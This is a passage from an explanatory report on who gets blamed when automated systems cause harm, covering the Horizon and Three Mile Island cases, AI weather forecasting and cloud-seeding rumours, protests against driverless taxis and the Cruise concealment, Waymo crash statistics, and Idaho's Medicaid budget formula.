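Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission criticised the plant's design and management, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. This is probably true, because the pumps would have kept running if nobody had touched them, but it is much less useful for deciding who was to blame. The accident would probably also have been minor if the control room had included a gauge for the water. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but had kept the reactor running, and they had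 told workers to test valves in ways that saved time and money.

Elish argues that journalists and investigators concentrated on the last people to touch the controls and neglected those who had decided what the controls would show. This makes the operators partial scapegoats, though she doesn't claim they were blameless. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) adds that the idea covers more than scapegoating, because blaming the operators also protects the system. Operator error calls for new operators or more training, but a bad control room means rebuilding the plant and perhaps every other plant of that design.

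The term also describes a risk in human review. If a clinician who checks refusals for WISeR, the Medicare programme, lacks the time to review them properly and a patient comes to harm, her name will be on the decision.

### What experiments find about blame

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people blame an organisation less when a machine does the harm, using eight studies of hiring decisions that disadvantaged women. More than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States took part, according to Gaskell's *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, apparently because they did not think a machine could be motivated by prejudice.

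Bigman and colleagues report that participants were less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, but also gave it less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality. In one study of Norwegian technology workers, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. But outrage rose when the researchers said that male programmers at a company known for sexism had written the algorithm. People seem to get angrier when they can see a human motive behind the discrimination.

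Bigman's own later work complicates this. In four studies with 1,252 people, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found that participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This result comes from a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the eight published studies, but it makes it unsafe to assume that people always regard machines as innocent.

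All these studies concern prejudice, and the published ones are about companies. A government official might get less protection from blame, because voters expect her to answer for her department whatever tools it uses. Dutch citizens held public bodies no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. That is compatible with Bigman and colleagues' main finding, because people can be less angry about a decision and still think the agency must answer for it. It fits less well with their finding about legal liability.

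In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked representative samples of Americans about a judge who either followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. Neither choice changed the blame in the way critics of such tools had feared, and advice from an algorithm had no more effect than advice from other sources. People who thought the judge was abdicating responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm blamed the judge more. The judge still made the decision, which may be why the algorithm did so little to deflect blame. When a department lets software decide alone, the public has no such obvious person to blame.

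Participants in these experiments are told what happened and who or what did it, which is the hardest part to establish in most real cases. For years, people who read about a convicted postmaster in their local paper did not think they were judging software, because they thought the postmaster was a thief.

When a system fails, the number of victims seems to matter less at first than whether they can find one another. Delegation protected ministers in England from blame for only four days, because every student got a result on the same morning and could compare it with friends' results and often with a teacher's prediction. Horizon's shortfalls appeared one branch at a time, in amounts that a careless or dishonest postmaster might have lost or stolen. Robodebt's false debts also arrived one letter at a time, and the scheme lasted more than four years.

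### How to tell a scapegoat from a culprit

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone morally responsible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes it hard to connect the person who acts with the person who suffers. To recognise a scapegoat, it is usually enough to ask who chose the system, who could have stopped it, and who knew it was going wrong.

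The Three Mile Island operators could have prevented most of the damage by leaving the pumps alone, but they were relying on misleading instruments that they had not chosen. Postmasters had not chosen Horizon either, and could not switch it off. They reported the faults they knew about, which ought to have counted in their favour.

People who know about a fault but have no power to fix it don't deserve much blame. A junior engineer who finds a bug and reports it has done her job, even if her managers ignore the report. A manager who reads it and still lets prosecutors tell courts that the data is reliable deserves far more blame. A manager who deliberately avoids reading it should also be held responsible, because otherwise officials could protect themselves by keeping the system opaque. Williams's phrase "should have known" covers that manager, and it applies especially well to an organisation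 that received complaints about the same software for more than a decade.

A computer program does not choose its task or know that it is doing harm, so it is never the answer to any of the three questions. But a person is not always at fault either. Software can fail in a way that competent people tested for and missed, and "the machine failed" is then an honest account. Johnson's version was not honest in that sense, because ministers had set the model's target and critics had described the likely result in advance. Albania's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly when it left responsibility for Diella's work with whoever legally holds the power to decide.

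Answering the questions requires records of who decided what. People who blame a government for a storm or a flood seldom have such records, but Horizon left an enormous number. Responding to the inquiry's first volume, Railton admitted that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm (Post Office, 2025). This is a large improvement on blaming postmasters, and it doesn't blame the software either. But it names nobody, so everyone can agree with it without anyone having to answer for the harm, which is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

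Williams has promised to be more specific. The law requires him to warn anyone he intends to criticise and to consider their reply before he publishes. In July he announced that he had sent the warning letters for two of the five remaining volumes and that the full report was still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). None of the five had appeared by mid-November. The police are also investigating, and in June a committee of MPs complained that Fujitsu had still not said how much compensation it would pay or when, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The delay is hard on victims, some of whom have died waiting. But the warning letters give Post Office and Fujitsu staff a chance to answer specific accusations with evidence, a chance that postmasters, who could not see inside Horizon, never had.

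## Weather: blame for harm nobody can trace

Fujitsu's records helped investigators trace postmasters' false shortfalls to faults in the Horizon accounting software. After a flood, there is no record of what the weather would otherwise have been, so it is hard to prove to a suspicious person that nobody caused the flood.

Governments forecast the weather, increasingly with AI, and some also try to change it. They mostly do this by cloud seeding, which means releasing particles into existing clouds to produce more rain or snow. No government controls the weather, so none has given that control to AI. According to Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding*, seeding can increase rainfall only modestly, over a limited area and for a short time, and it cannot create a storm. Automating a seeding programme would not make it more powerful, so the weather-controlling satellites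 in *Geostorm* have no real counterpart.

### How AI entered official forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services. On 25 February 2025 it became the first international centre to make a global AI model part of its regular service. The model, AIFS, produces a 15-day forecast in minutes. In July 2025 ECMWF added an *ensemble* version, which makes many forecasts instead of one to show how uncertain the outlook is.

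The American weather agency NOAA launched its own AI models on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The main one, AIGFS, is a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast that NOAA trained further on official data. ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that AIGFS uses 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's conventional model. AIGFS predicted the paths of tropical storms more accurately than the conventional model but their strength less accurately, and NOAA tried to correct this weakness with an upgrade in July 2026.

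A conventional model is a physical simulation that starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called an analysis, and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate what the air will do next. A learned model starts from the same kind of analysis but doesn't solve those equations. It learns by predicting each analysis in a long historical series from the one before. To forecast several days ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

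Forecasters have a model that often works, but they don't know why. "We like to know why you're getting the right answer," the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). ECMWF has published the weights of AIFS for anyone to download, so secrecy isn't the problem. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) turned the intermediate states of three models back into weather maps. It found that large weather patterns were physically consistent throughout the calculation, while small ones became more consistent with each step. This describes how a forecast develops, but it doesn't give a forecaster the reason for a particular storm track.

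Neither ECMWF nor NOAA has replaced its physical simulation with AI. ECMWF upgraded both its physical and AI systems on 12 May 2026, and its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) says that ECMWF does not aim to replace physical modelling. At the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters blend several physical and AI models as guidance and issue the official forecast themselves.

Conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana in October 2026, but DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there. A month earlier, the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that the model was predicting storm tracks better than the hurricane center's official forecasts. The center still has reasons to keep people in charge. Its own blend of models predicted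 Isaias's strength better than DeepMind's model did, and its operations chief, Dan Brown, says that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

Opacity matters less in weather forecasting than in most official decisions, because people can check a forecast against the weather. People in Florida could see where Isaias came ashore without understanding DeepMind's model.

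### Errors in extreme weather

A model can be accurate on average and still forecast rare events badly. Many AI models learn to minimise squared error, so they tend to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose today's conditions lead to 34°C half the time and 42°C the other half, and the local record is 40°C. Such a model will predict 38°C, so it will not forecast a record despite the 50% chance of one.

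Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models against ECMWF's physical simulation on record heat, cold and wind. Most of the AI models were better at forecasting temperature in general, but the simulation was better at forecasting record-breaking events. The further a temperature went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated how extreme it would be. Zhang and colleagues concluded that weather services should not yet rely on such models alone for early warnings.

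Part of the disagreement about extremes is over how to score the forecasts. Researchers who examine only the occasions when a record fell will never count a false alarm, so a model that predicts records too often looks good. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this in a second test, and the simulation still did better. But Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI models generally did better on scores that count both false alarms and misses. One of these scores can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which favours models that predict records less often. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while the simulation's were mostly false alarms. Meteorologists can measure both kinds of error, but they can't determine by measurement how many needless evacuations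 are as bad as one missed warning.

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by giving a range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, examined record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction to the physical ensemble reduced these misses about as much, though the AI still scored better overall. The weakness Zhang and colleagues found is therefore probably not permanent, at least for heat. None of the three studies tested rainfall, so they provide little evidence about floods.

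### Why claiming to change the weather attracts blame

People can blame a forecaster for a bad warning but not for the storm. Once somebody claims to alter the weather, a storm looks like the result of a decision, and its victims can ask who made that decision and whom it was meant to benefit. They cannot find out whether the intervention made any difference, because nobody can observe the weather that would have come without it.

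Researchers can estimate the average effect of cloud seeding by seeding a random half of a large number of suitable clouds and comparing the average rainfall from the two halves. But a family can't learn from that average whether seeding added to the particular rain that flooded their house. An expert can use physics to set an upper limit on what seeding could have done, though most people have to trust the expert's calculation.

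A forecast made before the seeding can also help show whether seeding caused a storm. Online rumours blamed cloud seeding when nearly two years' worth of rain fell on Dubai in 2024, but Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the rainfall well. GraphCast uses data on the state of the atmosphere and receives none on seeding flights, so seeding probably wasn't needed to explain the rain. Better forecasts could therefore clear people wrongly accused of making a storm, provided that the accusers trust the forecaster.

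### Charles Hatfield and the San Diego flood

In December 1915 a rainmaker, Charles Hatfield, offered to fill San Diego's reservoir at Morena Dam for $10,000 and to charge nothing if he failed. He worked by releasing a secret mixture of chemicals from evaporating tanks. According to Futility Closet's *The Rainmaker* (2008), critics said the storms credited to him elsewhere had already been on their way.

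Under the offer, the city would have to pay Hatfield for a full reservoir even if natural rain had filled it, though the deal seemed to carry no risk for the city. If natural rain filled the reservoir in one year out of five, for example, a rainmaker whose chemicals did nothing would still earn an average of $2,000 per contract.

Hatfield started work on 1 January 1916. It was raining at the reservoir by 5 January, and a ten-day downpour followed later in the month. The Lower Otay Dam broke and sent a 40-foot wall of water towards the sea, according to the City of San Diego's *Rainmaker Charles Hatfield*. The city's archive records 22 deaths, though other accounts range from 20 to about 50. Armed vigilantes are said to have gone after Hatfield, who fled on horseback.

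He then asked for his money, saying that he had filled the reservoir as agreed but was not responsible for the $3.5 million in damage. This was hard to defend, because if he had made the rain that filled the reservoir, he had probably also made the rain that broke the dam. According to Brewminate, the city's lawyers offered to pay him if he signed a statement accepting responsibility for the flood, and he refused.

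If Hatfield had caused the flood, the victims could blame the city for hiring him. Some did sue the city, and a judge ruled that the flood was "an act of God". Hatfield's own lawsuit was eventually dismissed. The courts had found that he did not cause the flood, but Snopes reports that demand for his services increased afterwards, so many of his new customers presumably thought he had. He never revealed his recipe, which a chemist might have been able to show was useless.

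### The Texas flood of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, more than a foot of rain caused flash floods in central Texas, the worst of them in Kerr County. At least 89 people had died by the time Insurance Journal's *Misinformation on Cloud Seeding Swirls After Deadly Texas Floods* (2025) appeared three days later.

A start-up called Rainmaker had seeded clouds in Texas on 2 July. According to TBPN Digest's *Rainmaker CEO Augustus Doricko* (2025), the flight released 70 grams of silver iodide, the usual seeding material. KRDO reports that the flight treated two small clouds near Runge, about 150 miles south of Kerr County.

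Social media users noticed the timing. One post on X began "Well … this is weird" and wrongly claimed that the flights had been in "the exact same area" as the flood. Value the Markets' *No, weather modification did not cause the deadly flash floods in Texas* reports that many posts mentioned the billionaire Peter Thiel, whose foundation had given Rainmaker's chief executive, Augustus Doricko, a $100,000 fellowship. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, a secretive data company that works for intelligence agencies and the military. These connections gave people a powerful man to suspect, though they had nothing to do with the rain.

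Doricko said that he and his family received death threats, according to KTTZ (2025). Other X users posted photographs of Rainmaker's office with its address, and X later removed them. He told the Daily Herald that he had always expected something like this, because people blame weather modification "basically every time there's been severe weather".

Meteorologists had several reasons to rule out the flight as the cause. The water came from very moist air, including the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry, and seeding cannot supply moisture. A foot of rain over a single square mile weighs about 790,000 tonnes, and two small clouds could not have held enough water to flood a county. The tiny amount of silver iodide doesn't settle the question by itself, because the particles only give water in a cloud something to freeze onto, and a little can affect a lot of water.

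The timing did not fit cloud seeding either. Seeding typically produces rain within about 30 minutes, according to EBU Spotlight's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods*. Czopek (2025) reports in *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation’s cloud seeding* that the two seeded clouds broke up between 3 and 4 p.m. on 2 July, more than a day before the flood. To cause the flood, the silver iodide from the flight would have had to outlast those clouds, travel 150 miles and greatly increase the rain from a much larger storm.

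The National Weather Service had also warned of locally heavy rain in parts of Texas days before the flood. This is weaker evidence than the Dubai forecast, because the warning did not predict a foot of rain in Kerr County. People who were already suspicious could blame Rainmaker for the extra rain.

Unlike Hatfield, Doricko published his records, and the flight logs helped fact-checkers refute the accusation within days. But people also circulated genuine Rainmaker documents as evidence against the company, because they confirmed that it had seeded clouds in Texas two days before the flood.

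### An attack on a radar, and laws against seeding

On 6 July a man climbed a fence in Oklahoma City and disabled a television station's weather radar. Southwest Ledger's *‘Veterans on Patrol’ member charged with vandalizing OKC TV station weather radar* reports that Veterans on Patrol, an anti-government group, had threatened to attack government radars, which it claimed were secretly changing the weather, and that it blamed government cloud seeding for the Texas flood. Police initially said they could not confirm a connection between the man and the group. He received a ten-year suspended sentence in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Man charged with vandalizing weather radar at Oklahoma TV station*.

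A weather radar sends out radio waves and measures what bounces back from the rain. It can't change the weather, and without it forecasters have less information for their warnings. Better forecasts will not reassure somebody who thinks the radar makes the storms.

Some American states have banned weather modification altogether, including Tennessee in April 2024, Florida in June 2025 and Louisiana in August 2025, according to SkyLedger's *30+ States Have Introduced Geoengineering Bills*, a campaigners' list. The first two bans came before the Texas flood, so the flood can't have started the movement. Florida's law carries felony charges and requires public airports to report aircraft fitted with weather-modification equipment, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida cracks down on ‘cloud seeding’ under new weather modification ban*.

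Lawmakers kept trying to pass more bans in 2026. In February the Wyoming House rejected one by 38 to 24. Wyoming Public Media (2026) connects the bill to the "chemtrail" theory, which holds that the trails behind aircraft are secretly sprayed chemicals. Meanwhile, Wyoming lawmakers were moving to let the state's own cloud seeding continue if somebody else paid for it. New Hampshire's House also rejected a ban in February, and Iowa considered making cloud seeding a felony. In Congress, Representative Greg Steube introduced a bill to make weather modification a federal crime, according to congress.wiki's *Air Quality Act* (2026).

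There is a reasonable case for regulating cloud seeding regardless of any theory about Texas. A company that seeds a cloud affects people who never agreed to it, and they may want a say even if the effect is small. But Steube's bill would also ban federally funded research, making it harder to learn how large the effect is. A ban would also do little to reassure people who believe the government already changes the weather in secret. Florida's airport reports may be more useful, since they would at least provide records to check after the next storm.

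### How far this applies to opaque AI

Rainmaker's technology was simple enough to explain in a sentence, and people still blamed it for a disaster. They could do so because Rainmaker had really tried to change the weather and nobody could see what would have happened without that attempt. The Texas case is therefore weak evidence about whether people distrust AI in particular, but it suggests that a government could explain an AI system perfectly and still be blamed for a harm whose cause nobody can trace.

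Many automated decisions are easier to trace than a storm. If the Dutch tax office had kept its risk model and a family's data, it could have rerun the model with a different nationality to see whether the score changed. Nobody can rerun the 4 July storm without the cloud-seeding flight. But only the tax office could have done that test, so the parents were hardly more able to trace the cause of their harm than the flood victims in Texas. The test would also show only how the score depended on nationality, not how the family's life would have gone without the investigation.

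If a government let an AI system decide when to seed clouds, people would ask after a flood whether the seeding had contributed to the rain and why the system had ordered it. If the model were opaque, officials might be unable to explain the order, and people could easily take their silence for guilt. A readable model would let officials explain the order, but determining whether the seeding had contributed to the rain would be no easier than it was for Doricko.

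People could blame AI forecasting if a flood arrived without a warning. They would ask whether the older physical simulations would have predicted it, and for now meteorologists can check, because they still run those simulations alongside the AI. A weather service that kept only AI models could no longer check. Comparing several AI models would be a poor substitute, since Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to make mistakes on the same events.

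## Transport: attacks on driverless vehicles

Driverless cars keep a detailed record of what they do, so investigators can usually work out how a crash happened. People still distrust the cars, and some have disabled them with traffic cones, smashed their windows or set them on fire. Attackers who gave reasons mostly cited concerns about safety, jobs and who decides what happens on public streets.

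California licenses driverless taxis but doesn't run them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to the companies, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may charge fares. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) points out that city officials have no regulatory power over the cars.

Opaque AI in transport is mostly in the driverless cars that the state licenses. A driverless taxi uses learned models to recognise objects and predict how other road users will move, and nobody can find a rule by reading those models' weights. Governments run other transport systems themselves, mostly with technology that engineers can inspect. Driverless metro trains generally follow fixed rules on closed tracks, most traffic lights use timers or simple responses to sensors, and human controllers direct air traffic.

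### Cones in San Francisco

By 2023, hundreds of driverless taxis were operating in San Francisco. They belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google. An anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel found that it could disable a taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass, according to Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*. The group did this dozens of times within a few months, KQED reports.

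In July the activists held a "Week of Cone" before a planned utilities commission vote on whether both companies could serve the whole city and charge fares, according to Mission Local. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, they said the cars were unsafe and took resources from public transport, and that regulators should listen to the people affected. In *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them*, Curry (2023) reports one member's complaint that residents had never consented to be "human guinea pigs". The technology blog Disconnect also objected to surveillance by the cars.

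None of these complaints depends on the cars' software being opaque. Someone who fully understood the software might still object that nobody had consulted her about the cars. Voting for a different mayor would not have helped her much, because the mayor could not remove them.

Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little effect on its fleet and could cause congestion. A disabled car does block the street, and people already disliked driverless cars partly for that reason. Koopman notes that the city's emergency services had complained dozens of times about blocked roads and disruption at emergency scenes.

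The commission approved the expansion in August 2023. A week later a Cruise car drove through a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. The DMV then limited the number of cars Cruise could operate.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. Koopman reconstructs the crash using an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car's software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. It lost track of her after the first impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

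The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and then pulled the car over, as programmed. The car dragged the woman 20 feet, although her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras, and stopped with a wheel on top of them. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to pull over immediately because of public complaints about blocked traffic. If so, those complaints, though reasonable, helped make this crash worse.

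By 3:45 the next morning, at least 100 Cruise employees had received an internal message about the dragging. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging began. The company showed government officials the full video but did not mention the dragging, and the DMV apparently missed it, possibly because of a poor internet connection. Cruise staff felt they had "dodged a bullet". The company also left the dragging out of its first two reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency.

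The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Koopman thinks it arguably did so more because it felt duped than because of the crash. Many of Cruise's leaders, including the chief executive, lost their jobs, and the company's cars stayed off public roads for months.

The investigators could time the software's errors to fractions of a second, so the technical opacity of its models did not prevent them from explaining the crash. The regulators lacked a fact that Cruise knew and chose not to point out, which is shallow opacity in Müller's sense. As with the flying cars in *Terra Ignota*, people were keeping the secret that mattered. The cone protests had begun months before the collision, so the concealment did not start the distrust, but it gave people a much better reason for it.

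### Fires and lost fares

In February 2024, a crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo car, and someone set it on fire by throwing a firework inside. Cuthbertson connects attacks like this with frustration over lost driving jobs and blocked emergency vehicles. That frustration was real, but it doesn't prove why this crowd attacked the car. They might have burned it simply because it was there and had no driver to stop them.

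In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against federal immigration raids. Opportunity probably also mattered here, since an expensive car that stops for anyone standing in front of it is an easy target, whatever the protest is about. Opposition to surveillance is a plausible motive, because the cars carry cameras and police can ask for the footage, but the fires alone don't show what the people who set them thought of driverless cars.

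The motive was much clearer in Wuhan in 2024, where taxi drivers protested against Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, because its cheap rides threatened their income. Explaining how the software worked would not have brought back their passengers, and making it safer would probably have led more passengers to switch.

The San Francisco activists' use of cones is easier to recognise as resistance than burning cars is. The cones did no lasting damage, and the activists explained their reasons and timed the action to a public decision. When someone burns a car without explanation, other people have to guess the motive, and they may attribute their own grievances to the attacker.

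### Stalled cars, closed lanes and new rules

When driverless cars meet a problem they can't handle, they generally stop, or pull over and stop. This is fairly safe when one car does it on a quiet street. But when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped around the city. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper that reconsiders this design, cites an Associated Press report that the cars "caused chaos". The distrust this created would have had an ordinary cause, since people could see the cars blocking the road.

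Waymo cars added to the traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state about what could be done, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). The article also describes a Waymo passenger who was helpless and in danger during an attack on the car. A human driver might have driven away, but a car that stops for obstacles can trap its passenger among its attackers.

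New rules that the California DMV adopted on 28 April let it impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet and let police cite the company when its cars break traffic laws, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, although a single cone on the bonnet had been enough to stop a Waymo in 2023.

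Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 cars. It said in its recall filing that the cars might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" fail to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear which fault affected which car. The cars returned to freeways in July with new software.

In November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states but continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. The DMV is asking for evidence that the cars can handle construction zones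 and emergency vehicles, which Waymo could provide without making its models easier to interpret.

Attacks on the cars have continued. Police arrested a man in July for allegedly attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). In Denver, where Waymo launched in September, the company attributes at least 30 egg attacks to one man, who reportedly blocks the cars with his Toyota and surrounds them with cones. Cuthbertson reports cleaning costs of $800 to $2,000 per car. The district attorney declined to bring criminal charges, considering it a civil matter. Without a stated reason, it is unclear whether the man objects to job losses, the company or something else.

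### How safe the cars are

The best independent crash figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

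The comparison is difficult because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave many crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. This test is subjective, but counting the doubtful cases raises Waymo's crash rate. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven relatively few miles.

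In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The company estimates the human injury rate from police records, increases it to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

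These choices make a large difference. For San Francisco, the human rate is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's figures up to March 2026, but 1.27 in those of Teoh and colleagues. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Most of it probably comes from the weighting, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers on either baseline, with 90% fewer injury crashes on Waymo's and 76% fewer on Teoh and colleagues' IIHS baseline.

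Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have fewer people in them to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of driverless cars from several companies, found that someone was hurt in 44% of comparable crashes when the car had passengers and in 14% when it was empty. The figure for human drivers was 66%. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Jang's figures on the more serious rear-end crashes are clearer evidence in favour of driverless cars, which ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them.

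Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough data on how far their cars drive. They warn that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a fleet "safe", since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

### Why a lower crash rate may not reduce distrust

Jonathan Adkins heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials. In its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as wanting people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video".

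He is right about the average, but a video can show a fault that the average leaves out. Millions of people watched the video of a Waymo trying to pass the highway patrol on a freeway. Both the IIHS comparison and Waymo's exclude freeways, so neither could have shown whether the cars were safe there. In this case, the regulator agreed with the people who were alarmed by the video.

The number of crashes can also rise while the cars become safer. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 although the rate per mile was falling. If a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate falls by a quarter, it will have three times as many crashes. Residents see and hear about these crashes without seeing how much farther the fleet drives.

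Driverless cars also make different mistakes from people. The investigators of the Cruise crash thought a human driver would not be expected to forget having just run someone over. And because the cars in a fleet share software, several can make the same mistake, as the seven Waymos did in May. A person could reasonably accept that the cars crash less often and still worry about an error that nobody has found yet.

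Some harms never appear in crash statistics. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department were near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. It also warns that robotaxis could draw passengers away from public transport, which is much safer than driving. Transport deaths in a city could then rise even if its cars became safer.

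### Whether familiarity helps

*Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 review, cites a public confidence score of 37 out of 100 for driverless vehicles. Yet Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so many people trust its cars enough to get in. If polls find that riders trust the cars more than other people do, the reason may be that people who already trusted them chose to ride. Suppose 30 out of 100 residents trust the cars and only those 30 ride in them. A poll would find complete trust among riders and none among everybody else, although nobody's opinion had changed. Pollsters could learn more by offering free rides to randomly chosen people and later comparing their opinions with those of people who received no offer.

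Interviews with riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) suggest that riding in driverless cars at least changes what people complain about. The riders found the cars too cautious, and one described a car that stopped for more than 30 minutes. They don't sound afraid of the cars, but they may not have been afraid before they rode in them.

Living among driverless cars is different from riding in them. San Francisco residents had seen the cars on their streets for a couple of years before the cone protests, and some came to dislike them more as blocked roads and near misses accumulated. Someone stuck behind a stalled car has to put up with its faults without getting a ride in return. For a taxi driver in Wuhan, seeing the cars work well every day would only make the threat to his income more obvious.

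## How people contest automated decisions, and whether reasons and review restore trust

A disabled woman who objects to the formula that sets her hours of home care can ask for a reason, appeal, or find a lawyer. She can't physically interfere with it, as a San Francisco resident can by putting a cone on a driverless taxi. Protest occasionally works faster, as it did for English students in 2020, but people who lose benefits one at a time have mostly depended on courts.

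Successful court challenges have not always ended the use of an automated system. Judges have often ruled on how an agency explained or adopted a formula rather than on whether the formula was sound, so some agencies could keep the formula by explaining or adopting it properly.

### Idaho's home-care budgets

In Idaho, about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities received care at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, paid for it. Once a year, an assessor recorded what help each person needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet, and software used this record to set a maximum budget for the person's care. For one woman in 2011, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and then made further adjustments.

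The state cut many budgets that year without saying why. Officials called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs. A federal court blocked the cuts because the letters did not let people prepare a defence, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The plaintiffs had meanwhile obtained records showing how the state built the tool.

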